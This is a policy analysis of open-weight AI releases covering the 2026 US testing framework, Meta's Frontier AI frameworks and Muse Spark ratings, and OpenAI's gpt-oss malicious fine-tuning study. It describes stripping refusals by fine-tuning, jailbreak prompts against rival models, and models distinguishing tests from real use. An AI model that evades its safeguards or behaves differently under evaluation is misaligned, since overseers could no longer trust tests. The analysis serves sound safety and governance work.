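President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own, providing for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. The testing would cover closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but exempt open-weight models from US companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework.

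The US had not banned foreign open models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over allegations that they had copied US models' abilities, and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls could still work if officials applied them at the right points. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

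US policy in late 2026 matched the NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, though that does not show that the White House was following it. Testing closed models also fits the idea of using them as an early warning. But the agency had wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights, and to make the results public where possible. Under the 2026 framework, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability would be a candidate for testing, while a US open-weight model with the same ability would not. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of marginal risk, since the open model's developer could neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help US open models compete, or on the assumption that they will stay well behind the closed ones.

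### Absence of evidence

The main objection to the 2024 test is that people can use it to treat a lack of evidence as a finding of low risk. GitHub argued in its comment to the NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. The agency found the evidence inconclusive in both directions, but in the fact sheet accompanying the report, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

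Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. They called for more research, and their finding on intimate images shows that the test can count against open models.

This is a reasonable defence of the test but a weaker defence of their advice to governments. They recommended that governments consider further policy interventions once research had reduced the uncertainty, if it showed significant marginal risks. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. This default would be reasonable if governments could correct their mistakes later, but they cannot recall published weights. The NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Early warning from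 closed models is a good answer to this problem if officials are prepared to act before open models catch up. The 2026 exemption leaves it unclear when they would act.

The 2024 judgment about software flaws shows how quickly a low rating can become outdated. It rested partly on a lack of known attacks and partly on better reasons, such as that the same tools also help defenders. Two years later, the White House chose hacking ability as the trigger for its testing. This shows why the researchers were right to list their assumptions, though it does not prove that their judgment was wrong when they made it.

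The researchers also acknowledged that the test cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it does not include a comparison of risks and benefits or a measure of what people lose if the developer holds the model back. The test covers only known kinds of misuse, and the researchers set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

### The comparison in November 2026

Tse and colleagues adopted the same comparison in their November 2026 framework for open-weight models. They observed that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, much as Kapoor and colleagues had found almost three years earlier.

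They also gave more weight to society's defences. In their framework, a release crosses a risk threshold when the danger from the model's abilities, its likely users and the settings in which they use it exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cybersecurity and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but unacceptable in one without them. This usefully extends the 2024 questions about defences, though a developer who publishes weights online cannot choose which countries receive them.

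According to Tse and colleagues, a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could do later. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model trained to reason through problems in steps. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around the model's safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to use. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to also test modified versions, as OpenAI had done with its own open-weight models in 2025.

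Even a careful test may mislead, because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. To address this, the framework calls for retesting whenever the training, the tools a model can use or the form of release changes materially. New tests of an open model can inform later releases, but a release that has already happened cannot be undone.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, gave itself more time to learn by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people gained access, including through an API, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had made weights public from the first day, starting with the smallest version. Z.AI instead expanded who could use the model, so it could have stopped the release at any point before the last stage.

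The framework still has the problem of missing evidence. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and said they would add it if such evidence emerged. But loss of control is among the risks for which waiting for evidence could do the most harm.

They were more cautious about how small increases in risk accumulate over successive releases, and advised developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

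## Meta's threshold: harm that would not occur without this particular model

The NTIA was deciding whether to restrict a whole class of models. In February 2025, Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, adopted an even more demanding comparison than the NTIA's for its own releases. Its Frontier AI Framework started with the disasters Meta wanted to prevent rather than a list of dangerous abilities.

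Meta (2025) named six such outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each came with one or more threat scenarios, which briefly described how someone might use a model to cause the outcome. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological procedures. In another, a model carries out an entire break-in of a fully patched company network for much less than criminals charge for the service. An outcome also had to be "net new", meaning nobody could yet achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

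A model's risk level depended on what it contributed to these scenarios:

| Level | What the model does | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Keep the model internal until safeguards reduce the risk |
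| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release |

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor", and explained that a model is critical if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This tests whether the model is a necessary cause. A released model is critical only if removing it, while leaving everything else in place, would make the scenario impossible.

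The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) described this as an outcome-based threshold, an alternative to thresholds that depend on capabilities alone. Knowledge of virology helps vaccine makers as well as terrorists, and an advantage of Meta's approach is that a developer has to ask what a person could do with that knowledge. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which announced the policy, also argued that open release was essential to American leadership in technology, and a threshold that few models could reach suited that aim.

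### The Llama 3.1 tests

Meta had already compared a model with existing tools before it released Llama 3.1 (up to 405 billion parameters) in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two uplift studies.

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the cybersecurity study, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. They first tried a hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group completed significantly more of the attack stages with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have improved their second result, which makes the lack of a clear gain somewhat more convincing. But a study of 62 people could still miss a modest effect.

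In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two, some with formal training and some without, spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. The control teams used only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, either overall or when each model size and each kind of weapon was analyzed separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such attacks.

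These studies compared Llama with the web, which is in effect a pre-AI baseline. The 2025 framework adopted a post-AI baseline by defining an uplift study as one whose control group could use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models".

### Two models that are each sufficient

Suppose two models, X and Y, are perfect substitutes that anyone can download. A small, unskilled group could make a chemical weapon with either model, but not without at least one of them.

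| Models available | Can the group make the weapon? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| X only | Yes |
| Y only | Yes |
| Both | Yes |

Applying Meta's test to X means comparing the last row with the row for Y alone. The group succeeds in both cases, so X is neither necessary nor critical. The same reasoning applies to Y. Yet the group can make the weapon only because somebody released at least one of the models.

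*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, raises this problem by asking whether a model still "uniquely" enables a scenario if another model would also enable it. Meta's definition suggests that it does not. The critique also asks what would follow if a small group of human experts could design the weapon. The scenarios partly answer this, because they specify how skilled the attackers are.

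The lower thresholds don't reliably catch X either. The high-risk rating applies only to models that don't enable anyone to carry out a scenario, and X does. If the control group in an uplift study already has Y, X gives no significant uplift, which points to a moderate rating and release. Once Y exists, the group can make the weapon with existing tools, so the outcome is no longer net new. Meta said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so the framework might stop covering the weapon.

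Meta's explanation of the test makes the same mistake by treating "does not uniquely enable" as if it meant "does not enable". Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model does not uniquely enable that part, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier". But it is no longer a barrier when X and Y are both available.

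Meta's test could also miss a real increase in risk, because it depended only on whether a kind of attack would happen at all without the model, regardless of how often. Suppose 100 groups would use X, and 90 of them would switch to Y if X disappeared. The other 10 don't know about Y or can't get it to run. Releasing X then adds 10 groups able to make the weapon, which is a substantial marginal risk. But the scenario would still occur without X, so on a literal reading X is not critical.

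The order of release matters here too. If X comes first, it is uniquely enabling, so its developer must stop, and then the developer of Y must stop too. The rule would therefore work if every developer followed it and assessed their models correctly, but after the first careless release it no longer restrains the others.

### The case for the rule

Meta could accept all this and reply, much as EleutherAI had, that withholding X would prevent no harm and would deprive legitimate users of a useful tool. On this view, blame is a distraction, and a release policy should depend on what releasing the model would change.

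This reply holds if the attackers can get Y, Y is as useful to them as X, and Y will stay available, as an open-weight model would.

The defence also covers only one developer's choice at a time. If the developers of X and Y both hold back, the group gets nothing, yet each developer could truthfully have said that its own restraint was pointless. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed, so neither shooter makes a difference alone. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. That gives developers a good reason to agree on a common limit, but a weaker reason for one of them to hold back when the other has already published its weights and cannot take them back.

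### What courts did about asbestos

Courts have faced cases in which each defendant could blame another. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered workers whom several employers had negligently exposed to asbestos. The workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Medical science could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so no worker could prove that better precautions by any one employer would have prevented it. Under the ordinary test of necessary cause, every employer would have escaped liability. The judges held each of them liable for materially increasing the risk.

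In *Fairchild*, one employer's precautions might have saved the worker, but nobody could tell which employer's. *Ford Motor Co. v. Boomer* (2013), a mesothelioma case in the Supreme Court of Virginia, is closer to the example of X and Y. The court set aside a verdict against two companies because the jury had applied too loose a standard, but it accepted that an exposure sufficient to cause the disease counts as a cause even if another exposure was also sufficient.

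The UK Supreme Court also dealt with a baseline in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). A woman had become ill after breathing asbestos at work and, like everyone else in the area, in the general atmosphere. Her exposure at work had raised her risk by only 18% over that background, so she would probably have become ill anyway. The court still held her employer liable.

These rulings show that a legal system can drop the test of necessary cause when that test would excuse everyone, but they don't show that a developer should withhold X. The courts were deciding who should pay for an illness that had already happened, and it can be fair to make a defendant pay even if that defendant alone could not have prevented the harm. The employers had also broken a duty to their workers, whereas what AI developers owe the public is part of the dispute. Finally, each employer's asbestos dust added to the danger,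 but a second copy of the same knowledge may add nothing for a group that has the first. The comparison therefore fits accidents, where each system adds its own risk, better than it fits deliberate misuse.

One of the judges' concerns does apply here. If nobody is responsible whenever two parties are at fault, neither has much reason to take precautions.

### What a court did about coal

*WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017) tested the claim that restricting one supplier changes nothing. The bureau, a US federal agency, had approved four leases covering about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. It told the public that refusing the leases would make no real difference to carbon emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere.

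The federal appeals court for the region rejected this assumption of perfect substitution. It found that the agency had no adequate evidence for the assumption, and that the assumption was irrational because it contradicted basic supply and demand. Taking that much coal off the market would tend to raise the price, which would lead some power companies to use other fuels. Other mines might replace much of the coal, but the agency could not simply assume that they would replace all of it.

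The judges ordered the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force. A similar challenge might be harder to win now, because the US Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews of this kind.

A ton of coal can be burned only once, and digging up another costs money, but anyone can copy a downloadable model for almost nothing. Withdrawing one model therefore does not make another scarcer or more expensive. The effect on scarcity and price that persuaded the court hardly applies here, and two open models could be much closer to perfect substitutes than two mines.

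Still, models can differ in ways that matter to an attacker, as GPT-3 and BLOOM did. A developer who says that attackers would use another model instead should therefore name that model and show that attackers can get it and that it helps them as much as the developer's own.

### The 2026 framework

In April 2026 Meta replaced its policy with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main question became whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defined as being a "material factor" in the outcome. The change resembles the one courts made in asbestos cases. One cause can be a material factor even though another would have been enough.

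Meta now uses the uniqueness test only in its definition of critical risk. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor, but dropped the sentence about scenarios that would not occur without the model. The test also matters less than it did, because a model that could contribute substantially is already high risk, and Meta commits not to deploy it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Uniqueness now mainly affects whether Meta must also restrict further development.

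Meta changed the baseline too. An outcome is now net new if people could not achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so it stays on the list even if a rival's model already makes it possible. The cyberattack scenarios similarly use as their baseline what attacks would cost in a world without frontier AI. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has existing AI models. The framework therefore uses a pre-AI baseline to choose outcomes but a post-AI baseline in one of the main ways it measures a model's contribution to them.

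Meta also considers rivals' models through what it calls a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and other developers. It uses this class to predict a new model's abilities, choose tests and judge which safeguards might work, and it promises to publish the comparison. In 2025 Meta also said it would consider the safeguards on existing models in the same class. The corresponding passage no longer includes that phrase, although Meta may still re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". Nothing in Meta's description of the reference class makes a dangerous model acceptable because its peers are equally dangerous.

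The new policy is more permissive in other respects. It replaces "stop" with "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 policy also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk sufficiently.

### How Meta rated its 2026 models

Muse Spark, the closed model that ran Meta's AI assistant, was the first model Meta assessed publicly under version 2 and a good test of the new threshold. Meta and the company Faculty built 44 tasks around the obstacles that would normally stop someone from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Meta gave the tasks to a version of Muse Spark with most of its refusal training removed, and to three open-weight models it did not name. An answer counted as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points.

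| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and operations | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 tasks and the open model on 29. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) still rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards. Meta could have argued for a moderate rating under the 2025 policy, with the open model in the control group. It would have struggled to call Muse Spark a necessary cause of any attack when anyone could download a model that did about as well.

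The scores are rough because the best open-weight model also graded all the answers, experts disagreed about what level of performance would help a real attacker, and Meta tested the models without tools such as web search. But the rating did not depend on Muse Spark being better than its rivals, so these problems matter less than they would for a claim about marginal risk.

Meta then added refusals and monitoring, and rated the deployed assistant's risk as moderate or lower. On one set of harmful biology questions, the assistant refused 98% of the time, compared with about 21% for Kimi K2.5 and 13% for DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese open-weight models. Someone refused by Meta's assistant could try one of these more compliant models instead. If the availability of substitutes were the only consideration, Meta would have had little reason to build such strong safeguards.

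Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. The assistant's faster mode refused about 30% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11% for the bare model.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) kept the high rating for chemical and biological risks, again before safeguards. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out a high rating for hacking before safeguards, even though the model scored well below two rivals. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59% on CyberGym, a test of work with software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of more realistic attacks, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both rivals were closed models with their own restrictions, so they were less certain substitutes than a downloadable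 model would have been.

Meta returned to open weights on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that the new model had extra safety training and met the framework's thresholds for release. The company pointed to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon.

The old test would have made releasing Muse Spark Open an easy decision. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but still behind Chinese models that had been out for months. Few attacks would be impossible without it. The Chinese models are not quite complete substitutes, since Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class that could run on two desktop computers, which makes private use easier. But an attacker with access to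 a server could choose a stronger model.

The decision is harder to justify under version 2. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open as an open-weight edition of Muse Spark 1.2 and announces tools for training it further. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, its chemical and biological abilities would be high risk without safeguards, and its hacking abilities might be too. Meta had relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce those risks in its hosted models, and publishing the weights undermines both safeguards.

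Meta recognised this problem in its framework by committing to consider attackers who retrain an open model. The most important evidence about Muse Spark Open is therefore how much dangerous help it gives after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards. A high refusal rate in the version Meta published would not be enough to establish this.

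## OpenAI's gpt-oss release, 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, runs on a single data-centre chip and comes close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on standard reasoning tests. Before the release, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous other people could make the models, because it could not patch or recall the weights afterwards.

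*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to estimate the worst harm that gpt-oss could enable. The researchers objected that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by checking how often the published version refused dangerous requests, even though an attacker could modify that version. This criticism is a little unfair to Meta, which had also run uplift studies on Llama 3.1. The researchers modified the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the result with human experts and other models.

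### The attacker and the comparison models

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They call the attack malicious fine-tuning. The attacker trains the model further, both to stop it refusing and to improve its skill in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues carried out this training with OpenAI's own best methods, which few attackers could match. It cut refusals to almost zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

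OpenAI did not try to make gpt-oss better at AI research, the third danger it tracks, because it thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little extra training would not change that.

The closed comparison model was OpenAI's o3, and the biology tests used a version of it without refusals. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with access to the web.

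### The biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own:

- Long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release.
- Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind that people usually learn from colleagues or by doing an experiment themselves.
- ProtocolQA, 108 questions that ask how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure.
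- TroubleshootingBench, 52 similar questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

Wallace and colleagues present most of the scores in charts. The model scores below come from an online summary of the study, PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and the expert scores come from OpenAI.

| Test (% correct) | gpt-oss as published | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best open rival | o3 | Experts |
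|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 0 (it refused) | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

These figures fit the paper's written account except on tacit knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues put the modified gpt-oss one point ahead of o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests, puts o3 first. A one-point difference matters little because some of the margins of error are several points wide.

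The modified model did far better than the experts on the long-form questions and far worse on ProtocolQA. It trailed Qwen3 by about 5 points on the long-form questions, a gap the researchers considered within the noise, and roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. It led the open models by about 4 points on ProtocolQA and 7 on TroubleshootingBench. The 7-point lead amounts to about four more correct answers out of 52, but the researchers found it statistically significant.

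SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

### The hacking results

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's. On competition puzzles that require professional skill, the modified model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network unaided, though OpenAI rated four of them easy and expected a professional to manage them all.

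The extra training barely helped. The published model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching through code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

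### The threshold argument and the marginal-risk argument

OpenAI gave two reasons why the release was acceptable, and they depend on different facts.

The first was that the model stayed below a fixed threshold. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful "counterfactual" help in creating a known biological threat. This definition also involves a comparison, because counterfactual help is help beyond what the novice could have managed anyway. But the researchers judged whether the model reached the threshold by comparing its scores with those of human experts and o3, so a strong open rival did not make the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified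 gpt-oss was not High in biology or hacking.

The second was that the model added little to what people could already download. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because at least one existing model came close on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious, writing that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

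OpenAI made the marginal-risk argument only for biology. Its hacking comparison included no open models, so the case for releasing a model with hacking abilities had to depend on those abilities falling below the threshold.

The evidence for the threshold argument is weaker than it looks. Much of it relies on gpt-oss being below o3 and o3 being below High, so any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. o3 was also a strong model. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, it scored 43.8% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology. The High threshold was apparently somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released within a few months of each other.

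### If the model had reached High

If gpt-oss had crossed the High threshold, the marginal-risk argument would not have been enough under OpenAI's ordinary rule. The company would have had to reduce the risk sufficiently before release, and its own researchers had just shown that a capable attacker could remove the model's refusals. (The next section covers the framework's clause on what rivals release.) OpenAI presented the comparison with open models as an extra question to ask even if gpt-oss was below High, so the comparison was an additional test rather than an excuse to release a riskier model.

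OpenAI did not say what it would have done if gpt-oss had been below High but far ahead of other open models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought the two questions together made the right rule for anyone determined to publish weights, provided that a bad answer to either would have stopped the release. He also pointed out that the rule lets a careful developer take more risks as careless ones take more, and that it depends heavily on what counts as a "significant" advance.

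To rely on the marginal-risk argument alone, OpenAI would have needed evidence about who could actually use gpt-oss and Kimi K2, which its study was not designed to provide. If the modified gpt-oss had reached High capability and Kimi K2 had been exactly as capable, anyone able to run Kimi K2 would have gained little from gpt-oss. But Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss might have brought the same ability to people who could not afford to run the larger model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured added risk only by test scores, and that models also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain.

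The researchers advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach High capability or beyond without any single release being a large step.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same point. In a post on the model's biology results, he agreed that gpt-oss was probably not much better than other open models at helping with biological weapons. But he thought that developers who wanted to avoid a race to the bottom should give more weight to the overall danger of models this capable than to that comparison. He gave a 25% chance that gpt-oss would look High in hindsight, and 35% for o3.

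He also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism, in expectation. This is one person's rough estimate, but it shows that a risk described as "small" can still mean many deaths. He thought the figure would have been larger if other developers had been at least as careful as OpenAI. Even so, he tentatively supported the release because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the longer term and to help safety research, including Redwood's.

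### What the reviewers said

Before the release, OpenAI sought outside comments on its methods from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench partly in response to doubts about ProtocolQA.

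METR (2025), which had made 17 of the recommendations, later published its own account. OpenAI counted 9 of those 17 as adopted, and METR counted 8. They disagreed mainly about the threshold. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them.

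This is the most serious criticism, because the case for release depended mostly on the threshold argument. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests in use, all except ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result could therefore have decided whether a model counted as High, but outsiders could not check what score would have crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had published that score in advance, readers could have been sure that it did not choose the criteria after seeing the results.

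One reviewer advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not.

OpenAI also declined to measure how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. It said the result would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests. This is a fair point about the tests, but an attacker with access to a more capable closed model would use gpt-oss mainly for requests that the closed model refuses, so much of gpt-oss's marginal risk would come from those requests.

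OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea or about people with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which a malicious user could download without paying for the training.

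METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version.

### Unequal effort

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it more dangerous but did not fine-tune the other open models. In OpenAI's own biology tests, those models also had no web browsing, although the researchers used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals. The study therefore compares a worst-case version of gpt-oss with nearly ordinary versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

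This bias makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the others, which works against OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. We can estimate how large the bias might be from how much gpt-oss improved. According to PaperNotes' figures, malicious fine-tuning and browsing raised its tacit-knowledge score by 7.7 points, from 68.0 to 75.7. If the same treatment had helped Kimi K2 as much, Kimi K2 would have been well ahead. On TroubleshootingBench, though, the treatment added only 2.7 points, and a similar gain would not have been enough for DeepSeek R1 to catch up. Unequal effort can explain gpt-oss's narrow lead on tacit knowledge, but probably not its larger lead on TroubleshootingBench.

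The researchers also compared the published gpt-oss without browsing to the other open models. On most tests, another open model scored about as well or better. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the worst case, which the study was meant to examine.

However, the same bias could cause the study to understate absolute risk. If Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 would also improve under malicious fine-tuning, the models people could already download were more dangerous than OpenAI's comparison suggests. One of them might have been closer to High than gpt-oss was, and the study could not have detected it.

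A less careful developer could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, by testing its own model lightly and trying hard to get dangerous answers from rival models. Its own model would then appear to add no risk. Anyone reading a claim of low marginal risk should therefore check which model the developer tested harder.

Testing every comparison model as thoroughly as the new one takes a lot of work, and Wallace and colleagues said they did not have the capacity to fine-tune them all. An independent tester could reduce the work by measuring each open model's full capabilities once and sharing the results with later developers. SecureBio has since built part of this, a public dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies. All the models were tested with identical configurations, so none had tools that another lacked, but the scores do not show what each model could do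 after intensive retraining.

### Tests as stand-ins for harm

Most of the biology tests ask harmless questions about skills that an attacker would also need. Researchers can run them safely, but nobody knows how well the scores predict whether a novice could make a weapon. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had worked in a laboratory pointed out that much of the necessary skill is physical, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and is hard to write down or test. By this account the tests overstate the danger, because a model could answer every question correctly and still leave a novice unable to do the work.

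Other critics thought gpt-oss was weaker than its benchmark scores indicated. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article said it had just enough narrow skill to match o4-mini on the usual benchmarks and was much worse at almost everything else. OpenAI's own results give this some support. Without browsing, the larger model got 78% of the questions wrong in a test of factual knowledge, though o4-mini did almost as badly, at 75%.

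The tests may also understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and used fairly simple tools, so someone with better data or tools might get more out of the model. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way, so the reduction seems to have given little protection.

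None of the tests gave novices a task with and without gpt-oss, which would have measured uplift directly. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that a central aim of their team's work in 2025 was to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. OpenAI's definition of High depends on the second question.

Test scores also don't measure how a release helps other developers, which Mowshowitz considered the main practical downside of gpt-oss. The model shows its full reasoning, so rival companies could train their own models on its output and work out some of OpenAI's methods. He expected Chinese developers to benefit most, and for that reason called the release a huge mistake, even leaving aside direct misuse. If he was right, part of the risk gpt-oss added came from helping developers build later models, and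 a comparison with the models available in August 2025 could not include that part.

### A comparison with a date on it

The baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. At first, OpenAI mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally better. OpenAI added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison when they came out, and concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same version of gpt-oss could therefore have failed the comparison in June and passed it in August.

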